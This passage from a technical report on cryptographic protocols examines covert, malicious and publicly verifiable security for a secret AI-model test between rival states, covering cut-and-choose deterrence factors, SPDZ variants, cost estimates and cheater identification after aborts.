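Three circuits with three-way splitting give a 2/3 · 3/4 = 1/2 chance of catching a cheat. Ten circuits with ten-way splitting give 0.898, and 25 circuits with five-way splitting give exactly 0.9. The formula 1 − 1/k therefore holds for the failed-simulation definition, which needs no splitting, and is nearly right for the strong definition when m is large. Designers can set ε to almost any value, but *Honorific Security* (Dai, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) describes how to determine the right value before a run as an open question.

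State B can also try to avoid detection by not answering when State A asks it to open a faulty circuit. The protocol counts this silence as cheating, so a crash at that moment could be mistaken for cheating. Aumann and Lindell also describe a version that handles this problem differently. State B prepares k packages, one for each circuit. Each package opens all the other circuits and contains State B's input labels for its own circuit. State A obtains one package by oblivious transfer. State B doesn't find out which, so it has to decide whether to cheat before it can know if State A will catch it.

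### The same trick in other protocols

The oblivious transfers must be secure too, and Aumann and Lindell protect them by the same method. The receiver makes two pairs of public keys, and the sender picks one pair to inspect. The receiver then sends two pairs of ciphertexts, each containing an encrypted 0 and an encrypted 1, and the sender again picks one pair to inspect. The receiver orders the other pair so that the encrypted 1 lines up with the message it wants. The sender multiplies each message into its ciphertext without decrypting anything. This leaves the wanted message intact and turns the other into 0. A receiver who wants both messages has to encrypt 1 twice in the same pair, and the sender catches this half the time. With k pairs instead of two, ε rises to 1 − 1/k.

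Later designs send less data per circuit. In Goyal, Mohassel and Smith's *Efficient Two Party and Multi Party Computation against Covert Adversaries*, State B derives all the random choices for a circuit from a short seed and at first sends only a hash of the circuit. To open the circuit, State B sends the seed, and State A rebuilds the circuit and compares the hashes. State B sends in full only the circuit that State A evaluates, so a higher ε requires more computation but hardly any extra traffic.

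*Fast Cut-and-Choose-Based Protocols for Malicious and Covert Adversaries* (Lindell, 2015) reduces the number of circuits needed. State A tosses a coin for each circuit to decide whether to open or evaluate it, so it usually evaluates several. If they give different results, State A uses the contradictory results as a key in a second, smaller secure computation, which gives it State B's questions so that it can work out the correct score itself. State B can't tell whether this has happened. If State A stopped instead, State B could build a circuit that goes wrong only when a certain weight bit is 0, and learn the bit from whether State A stopped. State B's cheating succeeds only if every opened circuit is correct and every evaluated one is faulty, so with k circuits ε is 1 − 2^(1−k). Eight circuits are enough for 0.99, compared with 100 under the formula 1 − 1/k, and 11 give 0.999.

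Protocols based on secret sharing can use a decoy run instead. In *From Passive to Covert Security at Low Cost*, Damgård, Geisler and Nielsen run a semi-honest protocol twice, once on the real inputs and once on zeros, without telling the parties which is which. After the parties have committed to their shares of the results, the protocol reveals the decoy, and they check every message in it. In the simple version, a party that cheats in one run has a 1/2 chance of having picked the decoy, so ε is 1/2. A more efficient version has an ε of 1/4 and takes about twice the work of the semi-honest protocol, plus some preparation of the inputs. The method needs an honest majority, so the two rivals would have to bring in a neutral State C.

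### Which state should garble?

State A would do better to garble the circuits itself. With maliciously secure oblivious transfers, Aumann and Lindell's protocol would then protect the weights even against a malicious State B, and only the security of State B's questions and the score would depend on ε.

The oblivious transfers would need that stronger protection. If State B, as the evaluator, obtained both labels for one bit of a question, it could try each label in a gate that computes the AND of that bit with a weight bit. The two output labels would be the same if the weight bit were 0 and different if it were 1. With enough extra labels, State B could read weights out of the circuit.

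This division of roles would also be far more practical, because the evaluator needs m transfers for every bit of its input. With three-way splitting, a model of 100 billion 16-bit weights would require 4.8 trillion transfers, while 5,000 questions of 100 characters would require 12 million.

State B would have reason to object that its inspection is protected only by the threat of State A getting caught, while cryptography fully protects State A's weights. With ten circuits, State A could try to slip in one that always reports a pass, and it would have about a 10 percent chance of succeeding.

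### Limiting the damage from an undetected cheat

Mohassel and Riva (2013), in *Garbled Circuits Checking Garbled Circuits*, criticise the all-or-nothing character of covert security. With ε = 1/2, a cheat has a 50 percent chance of learning the other side's input and giving that side a false result. They argue that some participants cannot tolerate this happening even once.

The definition allows an undetected cheat to expose the whole model, but the garbled-circuit protocol limits the leak. If State B garbles and a faulty circuit escapes inspection, State B still receives only α and β from State A. At perhaps 128 bits each, they can leak a few hundred bits of the weights. A state that relies only on the definition has to plan for losing the whole model.

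Mohassel and Riva propose a stronger guarantee, under which the result is always correct if the run finishes, and a cheat that escapes detection learns at most one bit of the other side's input. An older technique, dual execution, offered a similar limit but without the additional chance of catching the cheat. In dual execution, each state garbles a circuit for the other to evaluate, and a small secure computation then checks whether the two results agree. An honest state's circuit always gives the right answer, so a false result from the other circuit makes the comparison fail. The cheat learns one bit from whether the comparison fails.

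*Robust Publicly Verifiable Covert Security* combines dual execution with time-lock puzzles, which keep data hidden until someone has done a fixed amount of computation. A party that cheats undetected learns at most one extra bit and cannot make the result incorrect. With ε = 0.9, the protocol adds only about 10 percent to the overhead of the best comparable covert protocol. State B would risk exposure to learn just one bit out of 1.6 trillion, and State A could no longer get a pass by cheating. But a cheating state could still choose which bit to steal, so State A might find out whether the test contained a particular question.

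## How much cheaper is covert security today?

Aumann and Lindell designed covert security to save work, so two rivals should consider it only if it still takes much less work than malicious security. The saving has shrunk a lot since 2007, and what is left depends mostly on the deterrence factor ε. At ε = 1/2, a covert protocol may need only a fraction of the work of a malicious one, but at ε = 9/10 most of the saving is gone.

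### Why the states can't open a run that holds real weights

Most covert protocols open some copies of a step by revealing the random numbers used to make them, so that the other side can recompute every message. This is safe with garbled circuits because the garbler can open them before anyone's input is exposed. In a protocol based on secret sharing, the weights go in at the start, so opening a copy could expose them.

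In the first secret-sharing example, State A split its weight into two shares, sent 67 to State B and kept 75. State B would need the 75 to recompute State A's later messages, but the two shares together reveal the weight. Opening a single run would therefore give State B the whole model.

Dummy weights, such as zeros, don't solve the problem for two parties. State A chooses its own input, so it knows which run is the dummy and can cheat only in the real one. The decoy method described earlier hides the dummy from the parties, but it needs an honest majority.

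*Preprocessing Based Verification of Multiparty Protocols with Honest Majority* (Laud, Pankova and Jagomägis, 2017) checks a semi-honest run after it has finished. Each party prepares verified multiplication triples in advance and signs its messages during the run, which adds almost nothing to the running time. Afterwards the other parties repeat its computation on secret shares, which keep its inputs hidden, and see whether they get the messages it sent. This requires an honest majority. The parties have the result before the check begins, so the check can expose a false score but can't take back anything a cheater has already learned.

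Without a neutral State C, the two states must either check material they prepare before entering any secrets, or split their secrets so finely that opening one part reveals nothing.

### Spot checks on the SPDZ preparation

Much of the work in SPDZ's offline phase goes into zero-knowledge proofs that each state has encrypted its random numbers properly. A covert variant from 2012 relaxed the preparation, and SPDZ-2 followed in 2013 with both a covert and a malicious version. The covert check is a form of cut-and-choose:

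1. State A commits to c random seeds, derives a batch of random numbers from each seed, and sends all c batches to State B in encrypted form.
2. State B picks one batch at random to keep.
3. State A reveals the seeds of the other c − 1 batches. State B rebuilds them and compares the ciphertexts.
4. If everything matches, the states use the remaining batch. They also do all this with their roles reversed.

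A single malformed batch escapes only if State B happens to keep it, so ε = 1 − 1/c, as with garbled circuits.

The opened batches contain only random numbers, so a state caught cheating at this stage learns nothing about the other's secrets, as the strong explicit-cheat formulation requires. Damgård, Orlandi and Simkin prove in *Black-Box Transformations from Passive to Covert Security with Public Verifiability* that if the preparation meets this formulation and a maliciously secure online phase follows, the whole computation meets it too, with the same ε.

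For this part of the preparation, the states would now do less work with a maliciously secure check than with this covert one, and they would get a stronger guarantee. SPDZ-2's malicious version also used cut-and-choose, and it worked best with 32 extra ciphertexts for every ciphertext it checked. LowGear and HighGear went back to a simpler type of proof from the original SPDZ, which needs only two. The covert check needs nine at ε = 9/10.

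That leaves the generation of the encryption keys. In 2020, Keller's software package MP-SPDZ had no maliciously secure way to generate keys for LowGear and HighGear, so Keller used a covertly secure one. The resulting protocols are called CowGear and ChaiGear. Keller tested them on logistic regression with two parties, a task with more than a million multiplications in over 1,000 rounds:

| Protocol | Security | Time | Data |
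|---|---|---|---|
| LowGear without checks | Semi-honest | 134 s | 2.4 GB |
| CowGear | Covert | 1,174 s | 15.6 GB |
| HighGear without checks | Semi-honest | 540 s | 2.6 GB |
| ChaiGear | Covert | 3,709 s | 27.1 GB |
| SPDZ2k without checks | Semi-honest | 28 s | 8.2 GB |
| SPDZ2k | Malicious | 973 s | 109 GB |
| MASCOT without checks | Semi-honest | 267 s | 41.4 GB |
| MASCOT | Malicious | 2,337 s | 226 GB |

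CowGear, which is covertly secure, and MASCOT, which is maliciously secure, each took 8.7 times as long as their semi-honest counterparts. SPDZ2k was faster than CowGear in absolute terms, although it sent seven times as much data. The difference in traffic probably has little to do with covert security, because CowGear uses homomorphic encryption while SPDZ2k and MASCOT use oblivious transfer.

The table can't show what covert key generation saves by itself, because the software had no malicious version to compare it with at the time. It now has one, and MP-SPDZ's *Getting Started* lists LowGear and HighGear as maliciously secure and CowGear and ChaiGear as the only covert protocols. The states generate keys once and can then use them for a very large number of triples. Saving work on key generation would hardly reduce the total work in a test with billions of multiplications, so it seems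 a poor reason to accept a weaker guarantee.

### Shortening the MACs

The covert versions of SPDZ relax security in the preparation phase but keep the online phase maliciously secure. *Putting the Online Phase on a Diet* (Faust, Hazay and colleagues, 2023) relaxes the online phase too, which reduces the work needed for preparation. It applies the idea to TinyOT, a two-party protocol that computes on single bits and protects each one with a MAC.

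Suppose State A holds the bit 1. State B holds a key for that bit, say 110, and a secret number Δ, say 101, which it uses for every bit. If State A's bit is 0, its MAC equals the key. If the bit is 1, the MAC is the key with Δ added to it digit by digit modulo 2, which here gives 011. To pass its 1 off as a 0, State A would have to send 110 instead of 011, and it can only work that out if it knows Δ. With three digits there are eight possibilities, so it succeeds once in eight attempts. With t digits,

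ε = 1 − 1/2ᵗ.

A malicious protocol might use 40 digits or more. One digit gives ε = 1/2, three give 7/8 and four give 15/16. A cheating party that guesses correctly learns Δ and can then alter any other bit it holds.

Short MACs take less communication to prepare than long ones. Faust and colleagues measured a reduction of at least 35 percent in offline communication for values of ε up to 7/8. This saving is useful but much smaller than the cut in MAC length, presumably because much of the preparation has to happen however short the MACs are. The benefit would probably be smaller for the large matrix products in a transformer, because a 40-bit MAC is 40 times as long as a single bit but shorter than a 64-bit number.

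Short MACs also create a problem at the end of the run. If State A learned the score first and disliked it, it could then risk sending a false share with a guessed MAC. The explicit-cheat formulations don't allow this, because a state has to decide whether to cheat before it learns anything. To meet these formulations, both states could commit to their shares of the score and the matching MACs before either reveals anything. With long MACs the order matters less, because a guess almost never succeeds.

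### Turning semi-honest protocols into covert ones

Damgård and colleagues take a more general approach with two compilers, which convert any suitable semi-honest protocol into a covert one. Both achieve the strong explicit-cheat formulation. They treat the original protocol as a black box, so if someone invents a faster semi-honest protocol, the states can convert it without designing new checks.

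One compiler handles protocols without private inputs, such as the preparation of triples:

1. Each state picks a random seed for each of k copies of the protocol. It also chooses just under half of the copies to check, and obtains the other state's seeds for them by oblivious transfer. Neither state finds out which copies the other will check.
2. The states run all k copies. Both contribute to the random numbers in each copy, so neither can rig its own.
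3. Each state signs the messages, then recomputes what the other should have sent in the copies it is checking. If a message is wrong, it announces that the other has cheated.
4. If all is well, the states reveal which copies they checked and use one that neither of them did.

The deterrence factor is the share of copies that each state checks. If k is even, each checks k/2 − 1 of them, so

ε = 1/2 − 1/k.

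With three copies, each state checks one and ε is 1/3.

The states can't each open all but one copy, as the evaluator of garbled circuits can, because they would usually leave different ones. A copy that either state has checked is no longer secret and can't be used. To get a higher ε, they can check more copies and start again whenever none is left. With three copies and two checks each, ε rises to 2/3. But they leave the same copy only a third of the time, so they need three attempts, or nine copies, on average. In general, ε = 1 − 1/k takes k attempts with k copies each:

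average number of copies = k² = 1/(1 − ε)².

That requires 4 copies for ε = 1/2 and 100 for ε = 9/10. SPDZ-2's check needs only 2 and 10, because each state's encrypted batches are independent and the states can combine whichever ones are left after the check.

For SPDZ, Damgård and colleagues put covert preparation at roughly three times faster than the best malicious preparation at ε = 1/3. The covert version runs three semi-honest copies, so a single copy must be about nine times faster than the malicious version. At that ratio, four copies would still save a little over half the work at ε = 1/2. Nine copies would save nothing at ε = 2/3, and 100 copies would take 11 times as much work as malicious security.

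Their other compiler handles protocols with private inputs. Each state splits its secrets into m shares and gives each share to an imaginary player, which it runs on its own machine. The 2m players then carry out a semi-honest protocol together. Each state secretly receives the input shares, random numbers and keys of t of the other's players, so it can recompute every message those players should send. A state can't cheat without making at least one of its players misbehave, so

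ε = t/m.

As long as t is smaller than m, at least one share stays hidden, so the secret is safe. State A's players also send each other encrypted messages through State B, which can read only those to or from a player it is checking. The players compute shares of the score rather than the score itself, and reveal them at the end. Otherwise a state might see part of the score before deciding whether to cheat.

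With m = 2 and t = 1, the states run a four-player protocol and ε is 1/2. To raise ε to 9/10, they need ten players each and a protocol that stays private even if 19 of the 20 players pool what they know. In protocols where every pair of players has to multiply shares together, the work grows with the number of pairs, which is one for two players, six for four and 190 for twenty. The states also couldn't use BumbleBee, the semi-honest transformer system described earlier, unchanged, because it is built for two players.

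### How malicious security caught up

When Aumann and Lindell proposed the covert model, malicious security with garbled circuits took several hundred copies of the circuit, compared with ten for covert security at ε = 9/10. By 2013, cryptographers had reduced the number for malicious security to about 40.

Authenticated garbling, a method introduced in 2017, needs only one circuit. The states build it together from bits with MACs, much like those in TinyOT, so the garbler doesn't know which row of a gate's table stands for which values. If the garbler alters a row, the evaluator can detect the change, and the garbler can't aim it at a particular input. The single circuit takes more preparation than an ordinary one, but much less than ten circuits would.

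Silent preprocessing has made that preparation more efficient. The states run a short protocol that gives each of them a small seed. Each state then expands its seed on its own machine into millions of matching random numbers, without exchanging any messages. Checks against a malicious party mainly have to cover the short protocol, so they add little overhead. A covert protocol can also use silent preprocessing, but skipping checks then saves less.

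Covert security still has an advantage where malicious protocols lag behind semi-honest ones, as in two-party transformer inference. A generic compiler might let the states use new semi-honest techniques sooner, at least if they accept a low ε.

### Estimating a covert run of BERT-base

The transformer timings given earlier are all for semi-honest or malicious security, so the time and data for a covert run can only be estimated. The estimate below multiplies the time and data of BumbleBee's semi-honest run with 128 tokens by the number of copies that each kind of check requires. For comparison, it also applies the ratios between malicious and semi-honest security from Keller's two-party tests.

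| Security | Multiple of semi-honest time | Time | Data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semi-honest, measured | 1 | 2.6 min | 6.4 GB |
| Covert, ε = 1/2, separate batches | 2 | 5 min | 13 GB |
| Covert, ε = 1/2, joint runs | 4 | 10 min | 26 GB |
| Covert, ε = 9/10, separate batches | 10 | 26 min | 64 GB |
| Covert, ε = 9/10, joint runs | 100 | 4.3 hours | 640 GB |
| Malicious, MASCOT's ratio | 8.7 | 22 min | 35 GB |
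| Malicious, SPDZ2k's ratio | 35 | 90 min | 86 GB |

"Separate batches" stands for a check like SPDZ-2's, and "joint runs" for the compiler without private inputs. The covert figures assume that the states can move all the heavy work into a preparation phase that uses no weights or questions, and that each copy of this phase takes as long as a complete BumbleBee run. BumbleBee would need a redesign for this, because it processes the real inputs from the start. The estimate also leaves out the MACs and the online phase, which makes the covert figures too low. But the states could avoid much of the extra traffic by sending short hashes of the batches they expect to open, as some garbled-circuit protocols do.

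On these assumptions, covert security at ε = 1/2 is between 2 and 18 times faster than malicious security. At ε = 9/10, covert security with separate batches ranges from three times faster than malicious security to slightly slower, while joint runs are slower in either case.

The same multiples apply to the earlier estimate that a test with malicious security would take 158 days on 10,000 servers for a model with 100 billion weights. A covert test with separate batches would take just as long at ε = 9/10. At ε = 1/2 it would take about 32 days, but a state that tried to steal the other's secrets would have an even chance of escaping detection.

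## After a failed run, can the parties tell who cheated?

When a SPDZ run between two states fails the MAC check, an honest State B knows that it sent no false number, so State A or the equipment must be at fault. If a third state takes part, State B has two suspects, and the check doesn't distinguish between them.

Suppose States A, B and C hold the shares 60, 30 and 16 of the number 5, modulo 101, and State A sends 61 instead of 60. All three states see a total of 6, and the check fails because the MAC matches 5, not 6. The same would happen if State B had sent 31 or State C had sent 17. Each share on its own is a random number, so 61 looks no more suspicious than 60. In a large run, the states also check billions of values together in one random combination, so they don't know which value was wrong.

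Opening more shares doesn't identify the cheater. If the states revealed all their shares of the value, the MAC and the key, State A would claim 61 again, and the others would still see only that one of the three shares is 1 too high. This would also expose the key α. Revealing the shares of the triples would be worse, because the triples mask the secrets.

### Blocking a test with anonymous failures

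Spini and Fehr (2016), in *Cheater Detection in SPDZ Multiparty Computation*, write that a party might make a run fail because it expects a result it won't like, wants to learn the result and keep it from the others, or simply wants to do damage. Repeating the run is almost useless because the unidentified cheater can make it fail again.

Suppose State A expects its model to fail State B's test, and a neutral State C is helping with the computation. State A can send one false share in every run, so that each run fails before anyone learns the score. After five failed runs, State B will suspect State A. But State A can reply that State B is sabotaging the test to make State A look uncooperative, or that hackers have broken into State C's computers. The record would be consistent with all three explanations. A rule that counted every failed run against State A would let the other states frame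 it, but if failed runs had no consequences, State A could delay the test indefinitely.

Sabotage also takes very little effort. If a MAC check fails, the states lose everything they prepared under the same key. For a large model, one false number could waste months of computation on thousands of servers.

*SoK* notes that most protocols with security with abort are open to denial of service by a party that stops the run. One remedy is a protocol that always finishes, but this requires an honest majority. The other is to ensure that whoever stops a run can be identified.

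### What identifiable abort promises

Ishai, Ostrovsky and Zikas (2014) turned this second remedy into a systematic definition, identifiable abort. It changes one thing in the ideal model for malicious security. A corrupt party can still tell the trusted outsider to stop, but it must also hand over a list J with the name of at least one corrupt party and no honest ones. The outsider passes J on to everybody, so every honest party ends up with the same output, which is either

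s, or (abort, J), where J is not empty and contains only corrupt parties.

Identifying a cheater doesn't make the protocol fair because, as Veldhuizen and colleagues point out, that party can still take the result.

Authenticating each share separately may not reveal who cheated. State A could hold one MAC on its share under a key that only State B knows, and another under a key that only State C knows. But if State B then says that State A's MAC is wrong, State C can't tell which of them is lying, because it has only State B's word for what the key is. *Cheater Identification on a Budget* (Baum, Melissaris and colleagues, 2024) cites a 2012 proof that this problem is fundamental: a broadcast channel and ideal tools that connect two parties at a time, such as oblivious transfer, are not enough for identifiable abort against an opponent with unlimited computing power. Designers therefore add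 commitments or digital signatures that every party can check.

### Tracing a false share through commitments

Spini and Fehr use commitments that the original SPDZ preparation already produces. While making triples, each state publishes encryptions of its shares and can't later claim that a ciphertext contains a different share. Because the encryption is homomorphic, anyone can combine the ciphertexts to get a commitment to the same combination of the shares. Checking all of them would be slow, so the states do it only as a last resort.

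To save messages, one state acts as "king". The others send it their shares of each value they want to open, and it adds them up and sends back the total. With n states, the protocol divides the computation into n blocks and checks each one when it is finished:

1. The states jointly draw a random number e and combine all the values they opened in the block, using e, e², e³ and so on as coefficients.
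2. Each state broadcasts its share of the combined value. The king accuses any state whose share doesn't fit the numbers it sent earlier. If the king accuses nobody, the others can accuse the king of having sent them a wrong total.
3. After an accusation, the king and the states in dispute with it go on a list of suspects. The states then repeat the block with a king who is not on the list.
4. If nobody makes an accusation, the states run a MAC check on the combined value. They multiply the quantity that should be 0 by a secret random number, so a failed check doesn't reveal α.
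5. If the check fails, each state opens its commitments to the numbers it has broadcast. Any state whose numbers don't match has cheated.

Suppose State B is king and the block contains only two opened values. State A's correct shares are 60 and 12, but it sent 61 and 12. If e is 2, the coefficients are 2 and 4. State A's commitments contain 2 · 60 + 4 · 12 = 168, or 67 modulo 101, while the numbers it sent give 2 · 61 + 4 · 12 = 170, or 69. If State A broadcasts 67, State B accuses it. If it broadcasts 69, State B has no complaint, but the MAC check fails and the commitments show that the number should have been 67.

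An accusation alone proves little, because State C didn't see what State A sent to State B. The states therefore repeat the block with State C as king. If State A cheats again and gets into a dispute with State C too, all three states are on the list and the run ends. State B and State C then both know that State A lied, but an onlooker couldn't distinguish this from a conspiracy by the two against an honest State A. Spini and Fehr call this identification without agreement. Every honest party has identified at least one cheater, but if there are several, different honest parties may have identified different ones.

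If nobody cheats, the protocol is about as fast as ordinary SPDZ, since the number of extra broadcasts doesn't depend on the size of the computation. Disputes can at most double the work, because there are n blocks and at most n repeats. Opening the commitments takes much longer, but only a state that is willing to be publicly exposed can force the others to do it. A saboteur does less damage than before, because the states lose one block in a dispute and can keep using the key.

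The protocol identifies cheaters only in the online phase. State A could sabotage the preparation phase instead, and Baum, Melissaris and colleagues note that identifying cheaters there would require resource-intensive additions such as proofs of correct decryption.

### What does it cost to name the cheater?

In *Efficient secure multiparty computation with identifiable abort*, Baum, Orsini and Scholl (2016) attach a kind of signature to every share, and the parties can add up the signatures along with the shares. If a run fails, the honest parties always agree on a cheater. However, the number of broadcasts needed to prepare each multiplication grows with the cube of the number of parties, which is a bigger problem for thirty companies than for three states.

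Cunningham, Fuller and Yakoubov (2016), in *Catching MPC Cheaters*, go further with a protocol that identifies every party that breaks the rules. It adds a commitment to each share, but the parties check the commitments only if something goes wrong. Each honest party can then find the cheaters on its own, without further messages. According to Baum, Melissaris and colleagues, the drawbacks are that the parties have to generate all these commitments in advance and that the type of commitment restricts which prime they can use as the modulus.

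*Publicly Accountable Robust Multi-Party Computation* (Rivinius, Reisert and colleagues, 2022) describes a protocol that also lets the run continue after someone has cheated. The parties post all messages on a public bulletin board, including a commitment to every share. To open a value, each party posts its share and the data that opens the commitment. If these don't match the commitment, everybody knows who is at fault, and the others ignore that share. They can still recover the value because any t of the n shares are enough.

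Rivinius and colleagues compared their protocol with SPDZ and with Cunningham and colleagues' protocol, using three parties and a small neural network with about 118,000 multiplications. In Rivinius and colleagues' protocol, any two shares were enough to recover a value. The table shows how much data each party sent for one evaluation when nobody cheated.

| Protocol | After a cheat | Online data | Offline data |
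|---|---|---|---|
| SPDZ | Stops without a name | 3.8 MB | 0.9 GB |
| Cunningham and colleagues | Stops and names every cheater | 14.9 MB | 3.7 GB |
| Rivinius and colleagues | Names the cheater and can continue | 18.3 MB | 2.8 GB |

Rivinius and colleagues' online phase took 20 times as long as SPDZ's on a network without delay, and 11 times as long with a delay of 100 milliseconds. Cunningham and colleagues' protocol was faster when nobody cheated, but slower when it had to find a cheater.

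The choice of t matters more to the three states than these overheads. With t = 2, State A could no longer block the test after entering its weights, but State B and State C could pool their shares and read the weights. With t = 3, the weights would be safe even if the other two states colluded. State A could still stop the run, but the others would know it had done so. A state with a dangerous model to protect would probably choose t = 3.

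Researchers often recommend restarting a failed run without the cheater. That would work if State C were the culprit, but the states can't leave State A out of a test of its own model. Spini and Fehr also warn that colluding parties may have learned the result of the failed run and can change their inputs for the restart. If State C secretly worked for State A, they could learn that the model had failed the test, cause an abort, let State C take the blame and enter a weaker model next time.

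### Cheaper methods since 2024

Baum, Melissaris and colleagues avoid most of the computationally heavy cryptography. The parties sign every message and commit to their random numbers before preparing any triples. If the preparation fails, they reveal those random numbers, recompute all the messages and see who departed from the protocol. Revealing them is harmless because nobody has entered any secrets yet.

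In the online phase, State A can't reveal its random numbers without exposing its weights. The MACs on its shares come from a step in which State A is the sender and the other states are receivers, so only the receivers have to reveal their random numbers. If State A cheated in that step, at least one honest receiver can show that it followed the rules and still got a faulty message. In the preparation, each party sends 2(n − 1) more numbers per multiplication than in a recent protocol that doesn't name cheaters, or four more for three states. The online phase also needs more communication.

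In *Secure Multiparty Computation with Identifiable Abort via Vindicating Release*, Cohen, Doerner and colleagues (2024) settle for a weaker form of identifiable abort. Baum, Melissaris and colleagues put the method's overhead at roughly 50 percent for MASCOT-style preparation and explain that it works by revealing committed inputs after someone cheats. Revealing them is acceptable when they are random triples but not when they are a model's weights.

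Almost all these protocols need a broadcast channel, since otherwise State A could send one share to State B and a different one to State C. Kondi and Ravi (2025) point out that this channel may use more resources than any other part of the system. This is less of a problem for three states than for a large network, because three states can sign their messages and forward them to each other. *Multi-Committee MPC* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) addresses large networks by dividing the parties into committees, which would be of little use to three states.

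### With two states, was it a cheat or a crash?

Spini and Fehr say that two parties don't need a special method to identify a cheater, because an honest party knows that the other one must have cheated. However, they assume a perfectly reliable connection and machines that never break down. Without that assumption, State B has to decide whether State A cheated or the run failed by accident.

Signatures rule out some accidents. If a bad cable changes a message, the signature no longer matches and State B can ask for the message again. A false share with a valid signature must have come from State A's machine, although a faulty memory chip could have produced it. One such failure might be excusable, but if an honest machine made such an error in one run out of 1,000, two in a row would happen by chance only once in a million pairs of runs.

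Silence is harder to judge because a party may have crashed rather than cheated. Aumann and Lindell argue that it can still be treated as cheating, since an honest party can always recover from a crash. The party saves its input and all its random numbers to disk before the run, and saves each incoming message before sending its next one. After a crash, it restarts the machine and continues from the same point, at worst asking for the last message again. They say a crash that also destroyed the disk at a critical moment would be highly suspicious.

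They also offer a stricter definition under which honest parties never accuse anyone merely for stopping. Their main protocol can meet it, but only with fully secure oblivious transfer, which was slow in 2007. Two of their ideal models also have separate notices for a party that has stopped and a party that has cheated. The states could do the same, setting a deadline for resuming the run if a party goes silent and responding more seriously to a proven false message.

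Logging would be technically easy, since the earlier estimate for a large model put traffic at no more than 11 megabytes per second per connection, which an ordinary disk can store. Each state would keep its own log without ever having to show it to the other. But State B should refuse any message that differs from one State A signed before the crash. Otherwise State A could fake a crash, go back a few steps and send a different message after seeing State B's reply.

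The states may still dislike keeping a log, because it would preserve the seeds they would want to erase. A seed is a short string, perhaps 32 bytes long, from which a computer usually derives its random numbers. State B already knows the difference between each weight and the random number r that masks it, as well as its own share of r. To recover the weights, it needs only State A's share, which it could calculate from State A's seed. A spy stealing a model with 100 billion 16-bit weights would normally have to smuggle out 200 gigabytes, but a spy for State B would need only the 32-byte seed.

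State A could limit the risk by using a new seed for each block and destroying the old one as soon as the block had passed its check. This would shorten its exposure from months to hours or days. But if a fire or a cyberattack by another country destroyed both the machine and the current log, State A could not resume. Keeping a second copy in another building would protect against that loss, but spies could then steal the log from either building.

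## Can a cheated state prove it to others?

Suppose State A garbles the circuits in a covert protocol, and State B opens one and finds that it always outputs a pass. State B knows that State A has cheated, but it can't prove this to its allies, because State B could have built the faulty circuit itself. State A's reputation therefore suffers only with State B, which probably already distrusted it.

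Asharov and Orlandi illustrated the problem in 2012 with a citizen who catches a powerful company cheating and can't sue for lack of evidence. Their solution, publicly verifiable covert security, adds two programs to a covert protocol. Blame turns the victim's records into a certificate. Judgement takes a certificate and returns either the cheater's name or "none". The programs have to meet three conditions:

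1. The protocol keeps the strong explicit-cheat guarantee even if the cheater sees the certificate, so the certificate reveals nothing about the victim's input.
2. Whenever an honest state catches a cheat, Judgement names the cheater, except with negligible probability.
3. Nobody can make a certificate for which Judgement names an honest state, except with negligible probability.

Anyone can carry out the judgement, because it needs no further messages from either state. Outsiders must know which key belongs to which state, so the states register their public signature keys before the protocol starts.

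Every maliciously secure two-party protocol meets this definition automatically, because no attempt to cheat can succeed. Each attempt counts as an abort, so Judgement never has to identify a cheater. Such a protocol protects State A's weights but may leave State A with no proof that State B tried to steal them.

### Why signing every message is not enough

Even if both states sign everything they send, a cheated state may be unable to prove the cheating to others. If State B announces which circuits it wants to open, State A can stop responding when State B picks a faulty one. A covert protocol can treat silence as cheating, but State B can't show outsiders a message that State A never sent. Scholl, Simkin and Siniscalchi (2022), in *Multiparty Computation with Covert Security and Public Verifiability*, note that proving such an omission seems to require publishing the whole transcript.

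Using signed messages as proof can also harm the victim. Suppose State B encrypts its questions under its own key and later uses that key to hide which copy it is checking. To prove that State A cheated, State B would have to publish the key, and State A could then read the questions. A dishonest State B might also frame State A by finding a second key that turns an honest, signed message from State A into nonsense.

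Asharov and Orlandi build on the version of Aumann and Lindell's protocol in which State B obtains the openings by oblivious transfer. This hides State B's choice from State A, so State A can't stop responding only when State B picks a faulty circuit. Asharov and Orlandi replace the transfer with signed oblivious transfer, in which State B also receives State A's signature on the openings. The signature also covers the number of the opening State B chose. Without that number, State A could enter the same harmless opening in every position, and State B couldn't prove that it had asked for a different one. The transfer also has to guarantee that all the signatures are valid, or State A would sign only the openings that look correct.

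For ε = 1/2, their protocol needs three circuits and splits the evaluator's input three ways, just like Aumann and Lindell's. Its main drawback is that it uses slow public-key operations for every bit of the evaluator's input. Ordinary protocols avoid this with oblivious transfer extension, which uses a small number of slow transfers to produce millions of fast ones. Kolesnikov and Malozemoff (2015), in *Public Verifiability in the Covert Model (Almost) for Free*, built an extension that works with signatures. Compared with the best covert protocol of the time, theirs adds four signatures and, they estimate, makes the table of random bits behind the transfers about 67 percent wider.

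### A protocol with a 354-byte certificate

Hong, Katz and colleagues (2018), in *Covert Security with Public Verifiability*, did without signed oblivious transfer and produced what they believe was the first working implementation. Let State A be the garbler, and let k be the number of copies:

1. State B picks a random seed for each copy and sends State A a commitment to each seed.
2. State A also picks a seed for each copy, plus a random string called a witness. By oblivious transfer, State B gets State A's seeds for all copies except one, and the witness for the remaining copy. State A doesn't learn which copy that is.
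3. State A garbles one circuit per copy, deriving all its random choices from the seed. State B obtains the labels for its input by oblivious transfer. It enters its real questions in the copy it will evaluate and zeros in the others.
4. State A sends a commitment to each garbled circuit, but not the circuits themselves.
5. State A signs a record of each copy, which covers State B's commitment from step 1, the messages that transferred the seed, hashes of the messages that transferred the labels, and the commitment to the circuit. If a signature is missing or invalid, State B stops.
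6. State B uses the seeds to recompute everything State A should have sent in the copies it is checking. If something doesn't match, it publishes a certificate.
7. If everything matches, State B reveals which copy is left. It shows the other seeds and the witness to prove that it did not check that copy.
8. State A sends the remaining circuit and the labels for its weights, and State B evaluates the circuit.

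State A has to sign in step 5, before it can know which copies State B is checking. It can refuse, but only without knowing whether State B was about to catch it and before learning anything about the questions. In step 7, State A finds out which copy State B left unchecked, but by then State B already holds any certificate it is entitled to.

The certificate contains the signed record of one copy and State B's seed for it. To check it, an outsider first verifies State A's signature and State B's commitment. The outsider then replays State B's side of the seed transfer, which yields State A's seed. With both seeds, the outsider recomputes the whole copy and looks for the first message that differs from the record. If State A sent that message, State A is guilty. If State B sent it, the outsider rejects the certificate, so State B can't frame State A for the consequences of its own misbehavior.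 The certificate doesn't expose State B's questions, because State B entered only zeros in the copies it checked.

Hong and colleagues also don't need to split State B's input bits, because recomputing the label transfers reveals a spoiled label in the checked copies, as it would any other false message. With k copies, the deterrence factor is therefore 1 − 1/k, so two copies are enough for ε = 1/2.

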